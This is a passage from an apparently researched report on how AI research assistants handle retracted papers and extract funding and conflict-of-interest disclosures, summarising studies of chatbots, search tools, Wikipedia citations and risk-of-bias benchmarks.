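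VITALITY reveals little about sponsorship bias. Only 34 of the 1,330 retracted trials (2.6%) declared industry funding, and two-thirds did not report a funding source. Industry trials can also be biased without being retracted. A company that chooses a weak comparison drug or withholds an unfavourable trial gives journals no obvious reason to retract the trials it did publish. A tool could therefore handle every retraction correctly and still pass on the sponsor's bias.

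### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

AI systems also encounter retracted findings through Wikipedia, which developers use as training data and which search tools often retrieve. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards, with no warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

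The problematic Wikipedia citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a warning. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports medians ranging from 228 days in the physical sciences to 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences.

Wikipedia editors were slower to correct citations of papers that researchers had cited often. Shi and colleagues suggest that such papers may seem too authoritative to challenge, and some editors defended the ghostwritten glyphosate review because of its journal's reputation. Editors made corrections faster when RetractionBot, a program that compares Wikipedia's references with the Retraction Watch database, had flagged the paper.

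Shi and colleagues counted only warnings in the main text of an article, because many readers never look at the references. Their figures so include some citations that RetractionBot had already marked in the reference list. An AI system that reads the whole page could see that mark, but one that retrieves a single passage might miss it. Retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the about 1.6 million papers that Wikipedia cites.

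### What models know without searching

A model that answers from memory can warn about a retraction only if it learned of it in training. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open-weight models without internet access. Thelwall gave each model the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention online, and asked whether the articles had been retracted. All of the retractions dated from before October 2023, early enough for the models to have learned of them.

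The models classified most of the articles as unretracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). Their explanations were often wrong even when the classification was correct.

They did seem to be doing more than guessing. All three identified the same 14 of the 161 articles, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have produced about one such match. False alarms were also rare, at about 0.1% of the usable answers on 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted.

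Thelwall told the models to answer from the title and abstract, which may have made them look worse at recognizing retractions than they are. Many replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction, so they may have been searching the abstract for a notice instead of trying to recall one. The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. With the full text, the models identified these in eight of nine attempts. A label in the text was therefore much more reliable than the models' memory, although three articles are too few for a precise comparison.

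The models could not have identified which papers deserved retraction by closely analyzing their text. Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, and it answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in most journals.

Most users don't ask whether a paper has been retracted. In a 2025 study, Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, and asked it to assess the quality of each article 30 times. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o mini, apparently without searching the web. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or the specific concerns.

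Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that ChatGPT gave most of the articles high scores. When the researchers also asked whether particular claims from retracted articles were true, ChatGPT described them as true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and as false only 1% of the time. Some of those favourable answers could be right, since a journal may retract a paper for plagiarism even if its findings are accurate. The quality reports are more worrying, because a reader who asks for an appraisal needs to know that the journal has withdrawn the paper.

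A model might be able to identify a retraction but not mention it, just as models sometimes identified a statistical flaw without acting on it. Thelwall's later results suggest that failure to identify retractions is the larger problem, because the open models usually missed them even when asked directly. This remains uncertain because the earlier study used a different model.

### Chatbot answers and reference checks

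Other researchers have tested whether chatbots rely on retracted work when answering ordinary scientific questions. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a study by Weikuan Gu and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The article does not say whether ChatGPT could search.

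The same group then tested three chatbots on 93 retracted stem-cell papers (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *AI misuse of retracted literature*). They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" They do not say whether the chatbots had web search, although some of GPT-4o's answers to other questions included links.

| Model | Answers that used a retracted paper (of 93) | Answers that recognised the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
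|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The question asked for the retracted paper, so an answer could reasonably use it as long as it warned the user about the retraction. GPT-4o gave a warning in 62% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok 3 did in 46%. DeepSeek-V3 almost never used a retracted paper, but only because it usually made up a reference instead.

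These results are much better than those of the appraisal study, where no response mentioned a retraction, possibly because asking a model to identify a specific paper makes it more likely to find the paper's record. None of the three models described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

A careful author might instead paste in a reference list and ask a chatbot to pick out the retracted papers. Konradin Metze and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 21 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, as Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes. Its report does not list the versions or say which chatbots could search. The list had 132 references:

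- 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else;
- 50 papers by Boldt that journals had not retracted;
- 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt.

On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. They seem to have relied partly on Boldt's reputation, which justifies suspicion but doesn't show whether a journal has retracted a given paper.

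Even the lower error rate would make the method impractical for an ordinary reference list. If two of 1,000 references were retracted, a chatbot that found half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the others would produce one correct warning and about 45 false ones. Metze's team also got different answers when they repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later. In the repeat test, some chatbots replied that a paper was "worth double-checking", so the author would still have to check it.

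### Assistants that search the literature

Web search should help, because a tool that opens the journal's page can read the retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025, including general chatbots and three tools built for research. They report the version of each tool, but not whether it searched the web for each answer.

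They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. They asked each question twice.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted papers in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) | Repeated answers that changed between right and wrong |
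|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

The research tools did worst, which is surprising given their purpose. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on databases that are slow to record new retractions. The scoring may also have penalised tools for removing retracted papers from their collections, since they could not then have summarised those papers or explained their retractions in the later questions. But this can't fully explain the results, because all three tools also included retracted papers in their overviews without a warning.

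In the overview scores, a tool that failed to find the retracted paper got the same credit as one that found it and left it out. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little.

OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, answered all five questions correctly for only two of the 13 papers it could cover, according to the abstract Labenbacher and colleagues submitted to the journal.

*MIT Technology Review* got similar results in June 2025, when it asked four AI search tools questions based on Gu's 21 imaging papers. Consensus cited 18 of the retracted papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none mentioned the retractions. Elicit said it removes papers that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, marks as retracted.

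Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers instead of 18. This was one small test, and other parts of the product may have changed, but it suggests that better data can greatly reduce citations of retracted papers.

Tools can do better on well-known cases. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, turned the title of a widely discussed retracted paper into a question and put it to eight tools. Some of them, including one of Elicit's search modes and several "deep research" modes that browse the web, flagged the retraction. A tool that browses the web may find a famous retraction through any of several news stories, but most retracted papers receive little coverage.

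All of the versions that Labenbacher and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to today's products, but the problem has not disappeared. In October 2026, *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, when asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This example comes from a single prompt to an unnamed model version, so it can't show how often such failures occur.

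### Checking each paper against a list

A more reliable approach is to look up each paper in a list of retractions, so that the model doesn't have to remember anything. Most journal articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that stays the same wherever a copy appears. An assistant could use it as follows:

1. Collect the DOI of every paper the search returns.
2. Compare the DOIs with those of retracted papers.
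3. Remove any match, or add the date and reason for the retraction to the text that the model receives.
4. Check the references again in the finished answer, in case the model has added a paper from memory.

Data for identifying retracted papers already exist. The Retraction Watch database had over 65,000 retractions in June 2026, according to Retraction Watch, whose staff enter them by hand. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, acquired the database in 2023. Mo and colleagues note that software can now query it directly or download it.

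Publishers can also make retractions easier to detect. In 2024 NISO, a US standards organisation for libraries and publishing, issued a recommended practice for retraction notices. NISO asks publishers to put the word "RETRACTED" in the paper's title, link the paper to a free notice, and pass the new status on to databases. Thelwall's three accidental cases suggest that the word in the title would help even a model without search recognise a retraction. The practice is voluntary, and publishers have labelled retracted papers in many ways.

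A tool's purpose determines whether it should remove or flag a retracted paper. Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools should remove or flag retracted papers by default, but that general chatbots should usually flag them, since a historian, for example, may have good reason to ask about one. Flagging also protects users who have read the paper elsewhere and don't know it was retracted.

A lookup can fail in several ways:

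Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told *MIT Technology Review* that nobody has the resources to build a complete database of retractions. An assistant that downloads the database once a year will also miss recent retractions.

**Copies with another identifier or none.** A preprint, an early version that authors post online, usually has its own DOI. Thornhill found 119 retracted papers listed under two or three identifiers in the citation index. Tay points to a different gap, PDFs that users upload. A PDF saved before the paper was retracted has no retraction notice, and the assistant may not check it against a list of retracted papers.

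A review that pooled a retracted trial has its own DOI and may never have been retracted itself, so a lookup can find nothing wrong with it. An assistant would also have to check the trials included in the review. It could then warn the user, but it would need the data from each trial to correct the pooled average.

**Other warnings.** A lookup that checks only for retractions misses expressions of concern, such as the one on Study 329.

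**Flawed papers that journals have not retracted.** The glyphosate review went 25 years without being retracted. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on VITALITY, describes retractions as a small part of a much larger problem. Mo and colleagues cite an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patient data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44%.

Reviewers can look for such trials before anyone retracts them. INSPECT-SR, a tool developed with Cochrane's backing, contains 21 checks for signs that a trial is untrustworthy, such as implausible results. In a Cochrane review of ivermectin for COVID-19, reviewers used different checks, including whether researchers had registered each trial in advance and obtained ethics approval. They excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which substantially changed the conclusions. Mo and colleagues propose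 automating some of this work, but warn that a false alarm could delay sound evidence and damage a researcher's reputation.

### Scoring an answer that cites retracted work

Chauhan, who proposed the amplification index, also suggests a score for how well an AI system handles retracted papers:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

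If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. Mentioning a retracted paper as history or citing it with a warning does not count against the system.

Suppose an assistant writes a report with 40 supporting citations, three of them to retracted papers with no warning about the retraction. The report scores 1 − 3/40, or 0.925. A longer report with one such citation among 500 scores 1 − 1/500, or 0.998.

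The second score looks almost perfect, but Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar might get 0.998 without checking for retractions. This fits the researcher Anton Sokolov's estimate, quoted in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), that journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year. Chauhan therefore recommends using the score on disputed topics, where retracted papers are more common.

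A high score can also hide a serious error, because it gives every citation the same weight. Suppose only four of the 500 cited papers are trials that measured whether a drug works, and their effects are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 standard deviations. The average effect is 0.25, which suggests a modest benefit. If the trial with an effect of 0.8 is the retracted one, the other three average 0.07, or almost nothing, yet the score is still 0.998.

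The score also doesn't penalise invented references. If each answer in the stem-cell study counted as one supporting citation, GPT-4o would score 1 − 28/93, or 0.70, because it used 28 retracted papers without recognising the retraction. DeepSeek-V3 would score 1 − 1/93, or 0.99, despite inventing references in 82 answers. An assistant that cited nothing would score a perfect 1. Testers would need to confirm that the references exist and support the claims before calculating the score.

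They could also borrow VITALITY's method by removing the retracted papers from what an assistant retrieves, asking the question again and recording whether the conclusion changes. They would have to run each version several times, because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. The same test could show how much an answer depends on company-funded papers, if they know which papers those are.

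## Funding and conflict-of-interest records, and how well AI extracts them

An AI research assistant can check a paper against a list of retractions, but there is no comparable list of industry ties. Several records each hold part of the information, and most of the detail is in sentences that authors wrote for human readers.

### The main records

| Record | What it covers | Form | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
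| Disclosure statement in the paper | Funding and personal ties that the authors declare | Free text | Anything the authors leave out |
| PubMed's conflict-of-interest field | The statement, if the publisher passes it on | Free text | Empty for many papers |
| Crossref funding data | Funders of the work and grant numbers | Names, sometimes with an identifier | Personal ties such as consulting fees |
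| Trial registries | Sponsors and collaborators of registered trials | Separate fields | Other kinds of study, and investigators' personal ties |
| Open Payments (United States) | Payments that drug and device companies report making to doctors | Separate fields, with dates and amounts | Most researchers who are not doctors, and doctors without a US licence |

Disclosure statements contain the most detail. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors publishes a standard form for them, but each journal decides what authors must declare and where the statement appears in the paper.

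*The Search for Conflicts of Interest* (Gaur, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) checked PubMed's conflict-of-interest field for papers published in two toxicology journals from 1993 to 2022. In *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, which published the ghostwritten glyphosate review, 85 of 2,721 papers had any text in the field, and only 30 of those went beyond declaring nothing to disclose. In *Toxicology and Applied Pharmacology*, 240 of 5,753 papers had text in the field, and only 10 of those went beyond declaring nothing to disclose.

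About 96% of the papers' PDFs contained a phrase such as "Acknowledgment" or "Statement of Interest", although Gaur and colleagues estimate an error of about 10% in that count. An assistant that relied on PubMed's conflict-of-interest field would therefore miss nearly everything these authors had disclosed. This is partly because of the papers' age, since PubMed began showing the statements only in 2017. The field is more useful for research on common prescription drugs, for which Graham, Shiva and colleagues (2024) collected over 38,000 statements, mostly from such metadata.

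### One paper's ties in different records

*First Report of Response to Tarlatamab in a Patient*, by Cooper, Rekhtman and colleagues, describes how one patient responded to a cancer drug made by Amgen. The first author discloses consulting fees from Gilead Sciences and Regeneron, and research funding to their institution from Merck, Monte Rosa, AbbVie, Roche and Amgen.

In the online text, some company names carry a code from Crossref's registry of funders. In the first author's entry, Gilead has a code, but Amgen, the company with the most direct interest in the paper, does not. Merck has no code in that entry but has one in another author's. Two unrelated companies, one American and one German, use the name Merck, so a program that has only the name may be unable to identify which one paid.

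The codes can also mislead, because Crossref's registry is for research funders but Gilead's code is attached to consulting fees. A program that treated every code as a grant would list Gilead as a funder of the case report and leave out Amgen.

The first author also reports honoraria from MJH Life Sciences, a medical media company. The disclosure does not name any drug company that may have sponsored the event.

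Other records would fill only some of these gaps. A report on a single patient normally has no entry in a trial registry. Open Payments should list the companies' payments to any US-licensed doctors among the authors, including the dates and amounts missing from the disclosure statement. But someone would have to match each author's name to the right doctor and decide which payments matter to this paper.

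### InfluenceMapper

Language models read free text well, so researchers have started using them to collect disclosures. In *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) applied InfluenceMapper to 2,046 studies that IARC, the UN cancer agency, had included in its reviews of benzene, cobalt and aspartame. One member of the team works at IARC.

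The process had three steps:

1. A program called GROBID extracted the author names, affiliations and closing sections from each PDF. It failed completely on 15% of the studies, mostly old scans, so people copied out the text by hand.
2. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, trained on 7,861 annotated papers, listed the organisations in the text. It then classified each one's ties to the study (12 types, such as funding it or supplying data) and to each author (28 types, such as employment or consulting).
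3. People picked out the industry organisations with a list of 189 keywords and looked up names they did not recognise.

People had to do the last step because models were poor at telling industry groups from academic or government ones. A name like "Benzene Health Research Consortium" reveals little about which kind of group it is.

DeBono and colleagues identified 320 industry or industry-funded organisations, with 770 ties to studies or authors. Another 1,442 organisations were universities or government bodies. For the remaining 1,492, they could not identify the organisation or were uncertain about its connection to industry. If a tenth of those received industry funding, the number of industry or industry-funded organisations would rise by about 149, or nearly half.

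Depending on the substance, industry funded 4% to 8% of the studies, and 7% to 15% disclosed an industry tie of any kind. Trade associations funded 22 studies, which appeared in 16 journals over 37 years. Some of the other ties are probably harmless, such as a company supplying a chemical for a laboratory test. DeBono and colleagues did not examine whether the studies with ties reached different conclusions.

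They did check the paper itself for every industry tie the tool reported. The share of those ties that were correct is the tool's positive predictive value.

| Reported tie | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Company took part in design, coordination, data collection or analysis | 92% | 89% | 100% |
| Author had a job, board seat or shares | 100% | 100% | 98% |
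| Author was a consultant | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Author received a research grant | 83% | 59% | 54% |

The paper's abstract gives the value for ties between companies and studies as at least 98%, but one type of tie, taking part in the research, falls below that. The tool was much less reliable on grants to individual authors. For aspartame, it reported 55 such grants correctly and about 47 incorrectly. Disclosure statements often list many authors and funders together, so the model may have assigned some grants to the wrong person. Someone should check these results before using them to say that a named researcher has an industry tie.

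GROBID also failed to extract affiliations for 45% to 63% of the authors, depending on the substance. This matters because 52 studies had an author with an industry affiliation who disclosed no personal tie. But a university affiliation does not rule out a tie. In nine of the benzene studies, authors at the University of California, Berkeley, disclosed giving expert testimony, which DeBono and colleagues say was for defendants in lawsuits over benzene exposure.

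### GPT-4o and cancer trials

Jiasheng Wang and colleagues at Ohio State University used GPT-4o to analyse more than 2,000 trials published in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* between January 2010 and January 2025. The model extracted the drug tested, the company responsible for it, and the authors' affiliations and disclosures, so the researchers could count ties to that company and exclude fees from unrelated ones.

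*Under the influence?* (Chapman, 2025) reports that at least one author had such a tie in 72.6% of the trials. The share was 70% in the first five years, 77% in the next five and 72% in the last five. The first or last author, who usually has the most influence over a paper, had a tie in 61.9% of trials.

GPT-4o was 95% accurate when the researchers compared its output with a selection of human-compiled data, the university reported (Trinoskey, in *Large language model-assisted study examines conflicts of interest in clinical trials*). That figure does not separate missed ties from false ones. The true share of trials with a tie would be higher than 72.6% if all the errors were missed ties, and lower if all were false ones.

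The trends are also hard to interpret. Between the first and second periods, the share of trials whose first or last author worked for the company fell from 28.9% to 4.6%, while the share with a consulting or advisory role rose from 18.4% to 41.3%. Chapman quotes the researchers as saying that this may reflect a shift towards less direct ties. But authors did not report speakers' bureau roles (paid work giving talks for a company) before March 2015, which suggests that the journal's disclosure categories changed. Some of the apparent shift could come from changes in the journal's questions or from the model's errors in reading older statements.

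### The ties a tool misses

A tool can have a high positive predictive value and still miss many industry ties, because the measure covers only the ties the tool reports. Suppose a collection of 1,000 studies includes 200 with industry ties, and 120 of those disclose them. A tool correctly flags 114 of the 120 and wrongly flags two independent studies. Its positive predictive value is 98%, but it misses 86 of the 200 studies with ties.

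- Positive predictive value: 114 / 116, or 98%
- Share of disclosed ties found: 114 / 120, or 95%
- Share of all ties found: 114 / 200, or 57%

Of the 884 studies that the tool did not flag, 86 would have ties, or about one in ten. A perfect model would find only six of those 86, which would bring the share of studies with ties that are found to 60%.

Missed ties also make it harder to measure sponsorship bias. Suppose the same 200 tied studies are in a smaller collection with 200 independent ones, and that 70% of the tied studies and 50% of the independent ones favour a product. If the tool flags 114 tied studies and no others, the unflagged group contains 86 tied studies and 200 independent ones. About 56% of that group favour the product, so a reviewer who treated it as independent would measure a gap of 14 percentage points instead of the true 20.

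DeBono and colleagues did not test how many disclosed ties InfluenceMapper missed. Hardy, Ruths and King reported such figures in *Who Controlled the Evidence?* (2023) for an earlier system they built with a much smaller model. On a test set of 1,684 papers, it found 79% of the organisations and 68% of their ties to the studies. When given the correct list of organisations, it found 85% of the ties, so many of the missed ties resulted from missed names. Their strict scoring counted a name with one wrong word as a miss.

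Gaur and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 282 disclosure statements from PubMed, and it found 78% or 85% of the relationships, depending on the scoring method. Newer models would probably miss fewer, but they cannot extract relationships that authors never disclosed.

### How many ties go undisclosed

To estimate this, researchers need information from outside the papers. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for funding, employment and collaboration ties between their authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie only if it fell within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

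Ties were found for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed a tie anywhere in the text, including the affiliations. Even a perfect extraction tool would therefore have found only about 40% of the papers with ties. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

The public records were incomplete too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with CVs that some of the journals' academic editors had posted. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data (95% interval 5% to 25%). The true share of papers with ties is therefore probably above 49%, though not several times higher, because a small group of researchers accounts for most of the ties and a single known tie is enough for a paper to count.

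Editors' ties are even less visible. Of the papers handled by an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent tie to one of the four companies, and none of the published papers disclosed the tie.

The definition of a tie is broad. The most common kind was collaboration, which includes having co-written an earlier paper with a company employee, and some authors may not have thought of that as a competing interest. This is unlikely to explain all the missing disclosures, because papers that disclosed ties and papers that did not had a similar mix of funding, employment and collaboration. The researchers say they cannot adequately anonymise their data and have not released it, so outsiders can't easily check individual cases.

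In medicine, researchers often compare disclosures with Open Payments or similar records. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), a review of 81 papers, found that the share of disclosures fully matching such records ranged from 1% in a study of ophthalmology journals to 94% at trauma surgery meetings. The high figures came from groups in which most people had no ties and reported none. In one study of doctors who had each received at least $1 million from a single orthopaedic device maker, only 15% consistently named the company in their later papers.

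A mismatch doesn't always mean that an author concealed a payment. Most of these studies assumed that authors should report every payment, but an author might reasonably leave out a lunch paid for by a company with no interest in the paper. Leaving out payments from a trial's own sponsor is harder to excuse. *Discordant financial conflicts of interest disclosures between clinical trial conference abstract* cites a study of 344 US oncologists who wrote up trials that led to drug approvals. Of these, 32% had not fully disclosed their payments from the sponsor.

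In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author with an industry affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. The field's main association does not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement, so an AI tool would have only the affiliations and acknowledgements to work from.

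### Proposals for a public registry

Adam Dunn, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Sydney, has proposed a public registry of funding and conflicts of interest for all authors (Dunn, in *Can Data and A.I. Make It Easier to Manage the Impacts*). It would connect Crossref with ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identifier. Similar proposals date back to at least 2007, and *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* (Dunn, Coiera and colleagues, 2016) reviews the case for such registries.

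One version might work like this:

1. A researcher who consults for a company enters the tie once, with the company's identifier, the type of work, the dates and the amount.
2. When the researcher submits a paper, the journal retrieves all ties from the period its rules cover.
3. The paper's Crossref record links its DOI to the authors' ORCID identifiers.
4. An AI assistant that finds the paper follows those links and receives the ties as data, even if it cannot open the full text.

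Some public grant funding is already recorded in structured form. For example, the US National Science Foundation's repository has a record for *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, the InfluenceMapper paper, with the sponsor and award number in separate fields.

A registry would describe a tie the same way in every paper, and corrections could reach papers already in print. But if authors filled it in themselves, many would leave out the ties they now omit from papers. Importing records of the payments that companies must report by law would help, though mainly for doctors and only in countries with such laws. Neither authors' entries nor payment records would expose ghostwriting. Dunn also suggests using the data to estimate which kinds of tie predict bias.

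DeBono and colleagues propose, more modestly, that journals put all funding and conflicts of interest in the public metadata of every paper, even those behind a paywall. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest just adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form in their field.

### Whether disclosure policies change anything

Nearly all medical journals now have a disclosure policy for authors. In the surveys covered by *Research on policy mechanisms*, a median of 97% of journals had one, compared with a median of 32% for editor policies. Compliance has not clearly improved since 2009, even though most of the compliance studies only checked whether a paper had a statement, not whether it was accurate.

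How a disclosure policy is designed can make some difference. After one German medical journal adopted the international editors' guidelines, its authors reported significantly more conflicts of interest, compared with journals that had not changed their forms.

It is less clear that readers use the information. American obstetricians and gynaecologists said in a survey that doctors should discount claims from researchers with conflicts of interest, but doctors from the same group did not do so in a randomised simulation. A randomised trial with French general practitioners also found that the information had no effect on their confidence in abstracts' conclusions. These results seem to conflict with the internists' strong reaction to industry funding in the 2012 survey. Readers may react more strongly to a company funding a trial than to an author's personal ties, or may notice the information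 only when it is prominent.

*Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* concludes that disclosure policies are not particularly effective at reducing the risk of bias. That is plausible, but most of the experiments it covers measured readers' reactions, not whether research became less biased. Even if ordinary readers ignore disclosures, a reviewer can use them to repeat a meta-analysis without company-funded trials.

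### Interests other than industry's

A Schachtman Law blog post, whose author plainly opposes IARC, objects that researchers used InfluenceMapper to look for ties to manufacturers but not to lawyers who sue them. It cites a 2018 commentary defending IARC, alleging that three of the four authors had worked for people suing companies but only one disclosed it.

The objection is partly right. InfluenceMapper extracts every organisation it finds, and the focus on industry comes from the keyword list people apply afterwards. DeBono and colleagues counted expert testimony for defendants even when the statement named no company, but gave no count of testimony for plaintiffs. They also counted any non-governmental organisation with business funding as an industry entity, including the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both car makers and the US government.

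Other researchers could rerun the tool with keywords for law firms, campaign groups and litigation funders, and report those ties separately, though they would face the same problem of undisclosed ties. Some interests belong to an institution rather than an author, such as a university's shares in a company whose drug its staff are testing. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these. A tool that reads only authors' statements would usually miss these conflicts, because the authors may not know what their university owns.

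## Tests of automated systematic reviewing, and whether they measure industry bias

An AI system could extract every funder correctly and still write a review that never mentions them. Studies that test AI on parts of the reviewing process might show whether the systems take funding into account. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, found 229 of these studies by December 2025, covering 440 tasks such as screening papers, extracting data and assessing quality.

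Each study compared the AI system's output with a reference standard, usually human reviewers' answers. A high score shows that the system can reproduce those answers. It is evidence of how the system handles industry bias only if the reviewers took it into account.

### Agreement with human risk-of-bias ratings

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave 200 trial reports to four models from 2025: ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0. Cochrane reviewers had already rated 100 of the trials with RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2. The other 100 already had RoB 2 ratings from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. Nyrhi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

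The models' agreement with the published ratings, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 and from 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2. These figures are low, but trained human reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, according to earlier work that Nyrhi and colleagues cite. A model as good as a human reviewer would therefore disagree with the published ratings much of the time. Most of the models were also too strict. ChatGPT o3 identified 55% of the trials that people had rated as high risk on RoB 2, but only 38% of its own high-risk ratings matched theirs.

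The models correctly identified the trials' registration numbers but did not retrieve the public protocols, even when the prompt told them to. This failure is particularly relevant to industry trials because a reviewer compares the paper with the protocol to find out whether a company switched outcomes. The researchers used the chat versions with no extra features turned on, so the models may have had no way to search. An agent with web access might do better, but a tester would need to check that it had opened the protocol.

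In other tests, the model's input was unlikely to identify the sponsor. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* compares the model's ratings with Cochrane's, but the model received only the text of each trial's methods, and funding statements usually appear elsewhere in a paper.

In 2026, Wang, Murad and Rajjo ran a similar comparison with ROBINS-I, a tool for appraising non-randomised studies. They used 171 studies and included only those that two human teams had rated the same way. Depending on the domain, Claude's ratings agreed between two runs 79.5% to 98% of the time, but they agreed with the human teams' ratings only 14.4% to 68.5% of the time. On the overall rating, Gemini matched the humans for 40% of studies and GPT for 23%, even though the researchers counted only studies that a model had rated the same way twice.

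### Benchmarks built on Cochrane's tools and reviews

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that developers can reuse to test each new model. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called RoBBR, built from 700 papers that reviewers had already rated for risk of bias, 204 of them for Cochrane reviews. The model is given a paper and the definition of one kind of bias, and rates the risk as low, high or unclear. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best models tested, both scored about 42 out of 100 on a measure that gives the three ratings equal weight.

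One of RoBBR's examples concerns selective reporting in a trial of ways to prevent leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. The researchers had planned to use blood tests at 6 and 12 months, but operational problems made those results unusable, so they relied on a skin test at 18 months. A model can find this change because the paper describes it. If a company switches outcomes without saying so, the model needs the protocol or registry entry to detect the switch.

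Developers also use reviewers' ratings to train models. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small model when its answer matched the human reviewers' and, to a lesser extent, favoured answers with better reasoning. The model's accuracy on RoBBR's Cochrane papers was 58%, compared with 36% without this training. A model trained only to match such ratings gets no reward for mentioning the funder, and it loses reward if considering the funder leads it to a rating that differs from the reviewers'.

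Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, used ratings from their own experts rather than from Cochrane reviews. The experts applied RoB 2 to 521 trials in children, and the researchers tested four models on the 245 that the experts had assessed without AI help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 0.71 out of 1 when it had the full paper. The models often answered "no information" when the paper contained the answer.

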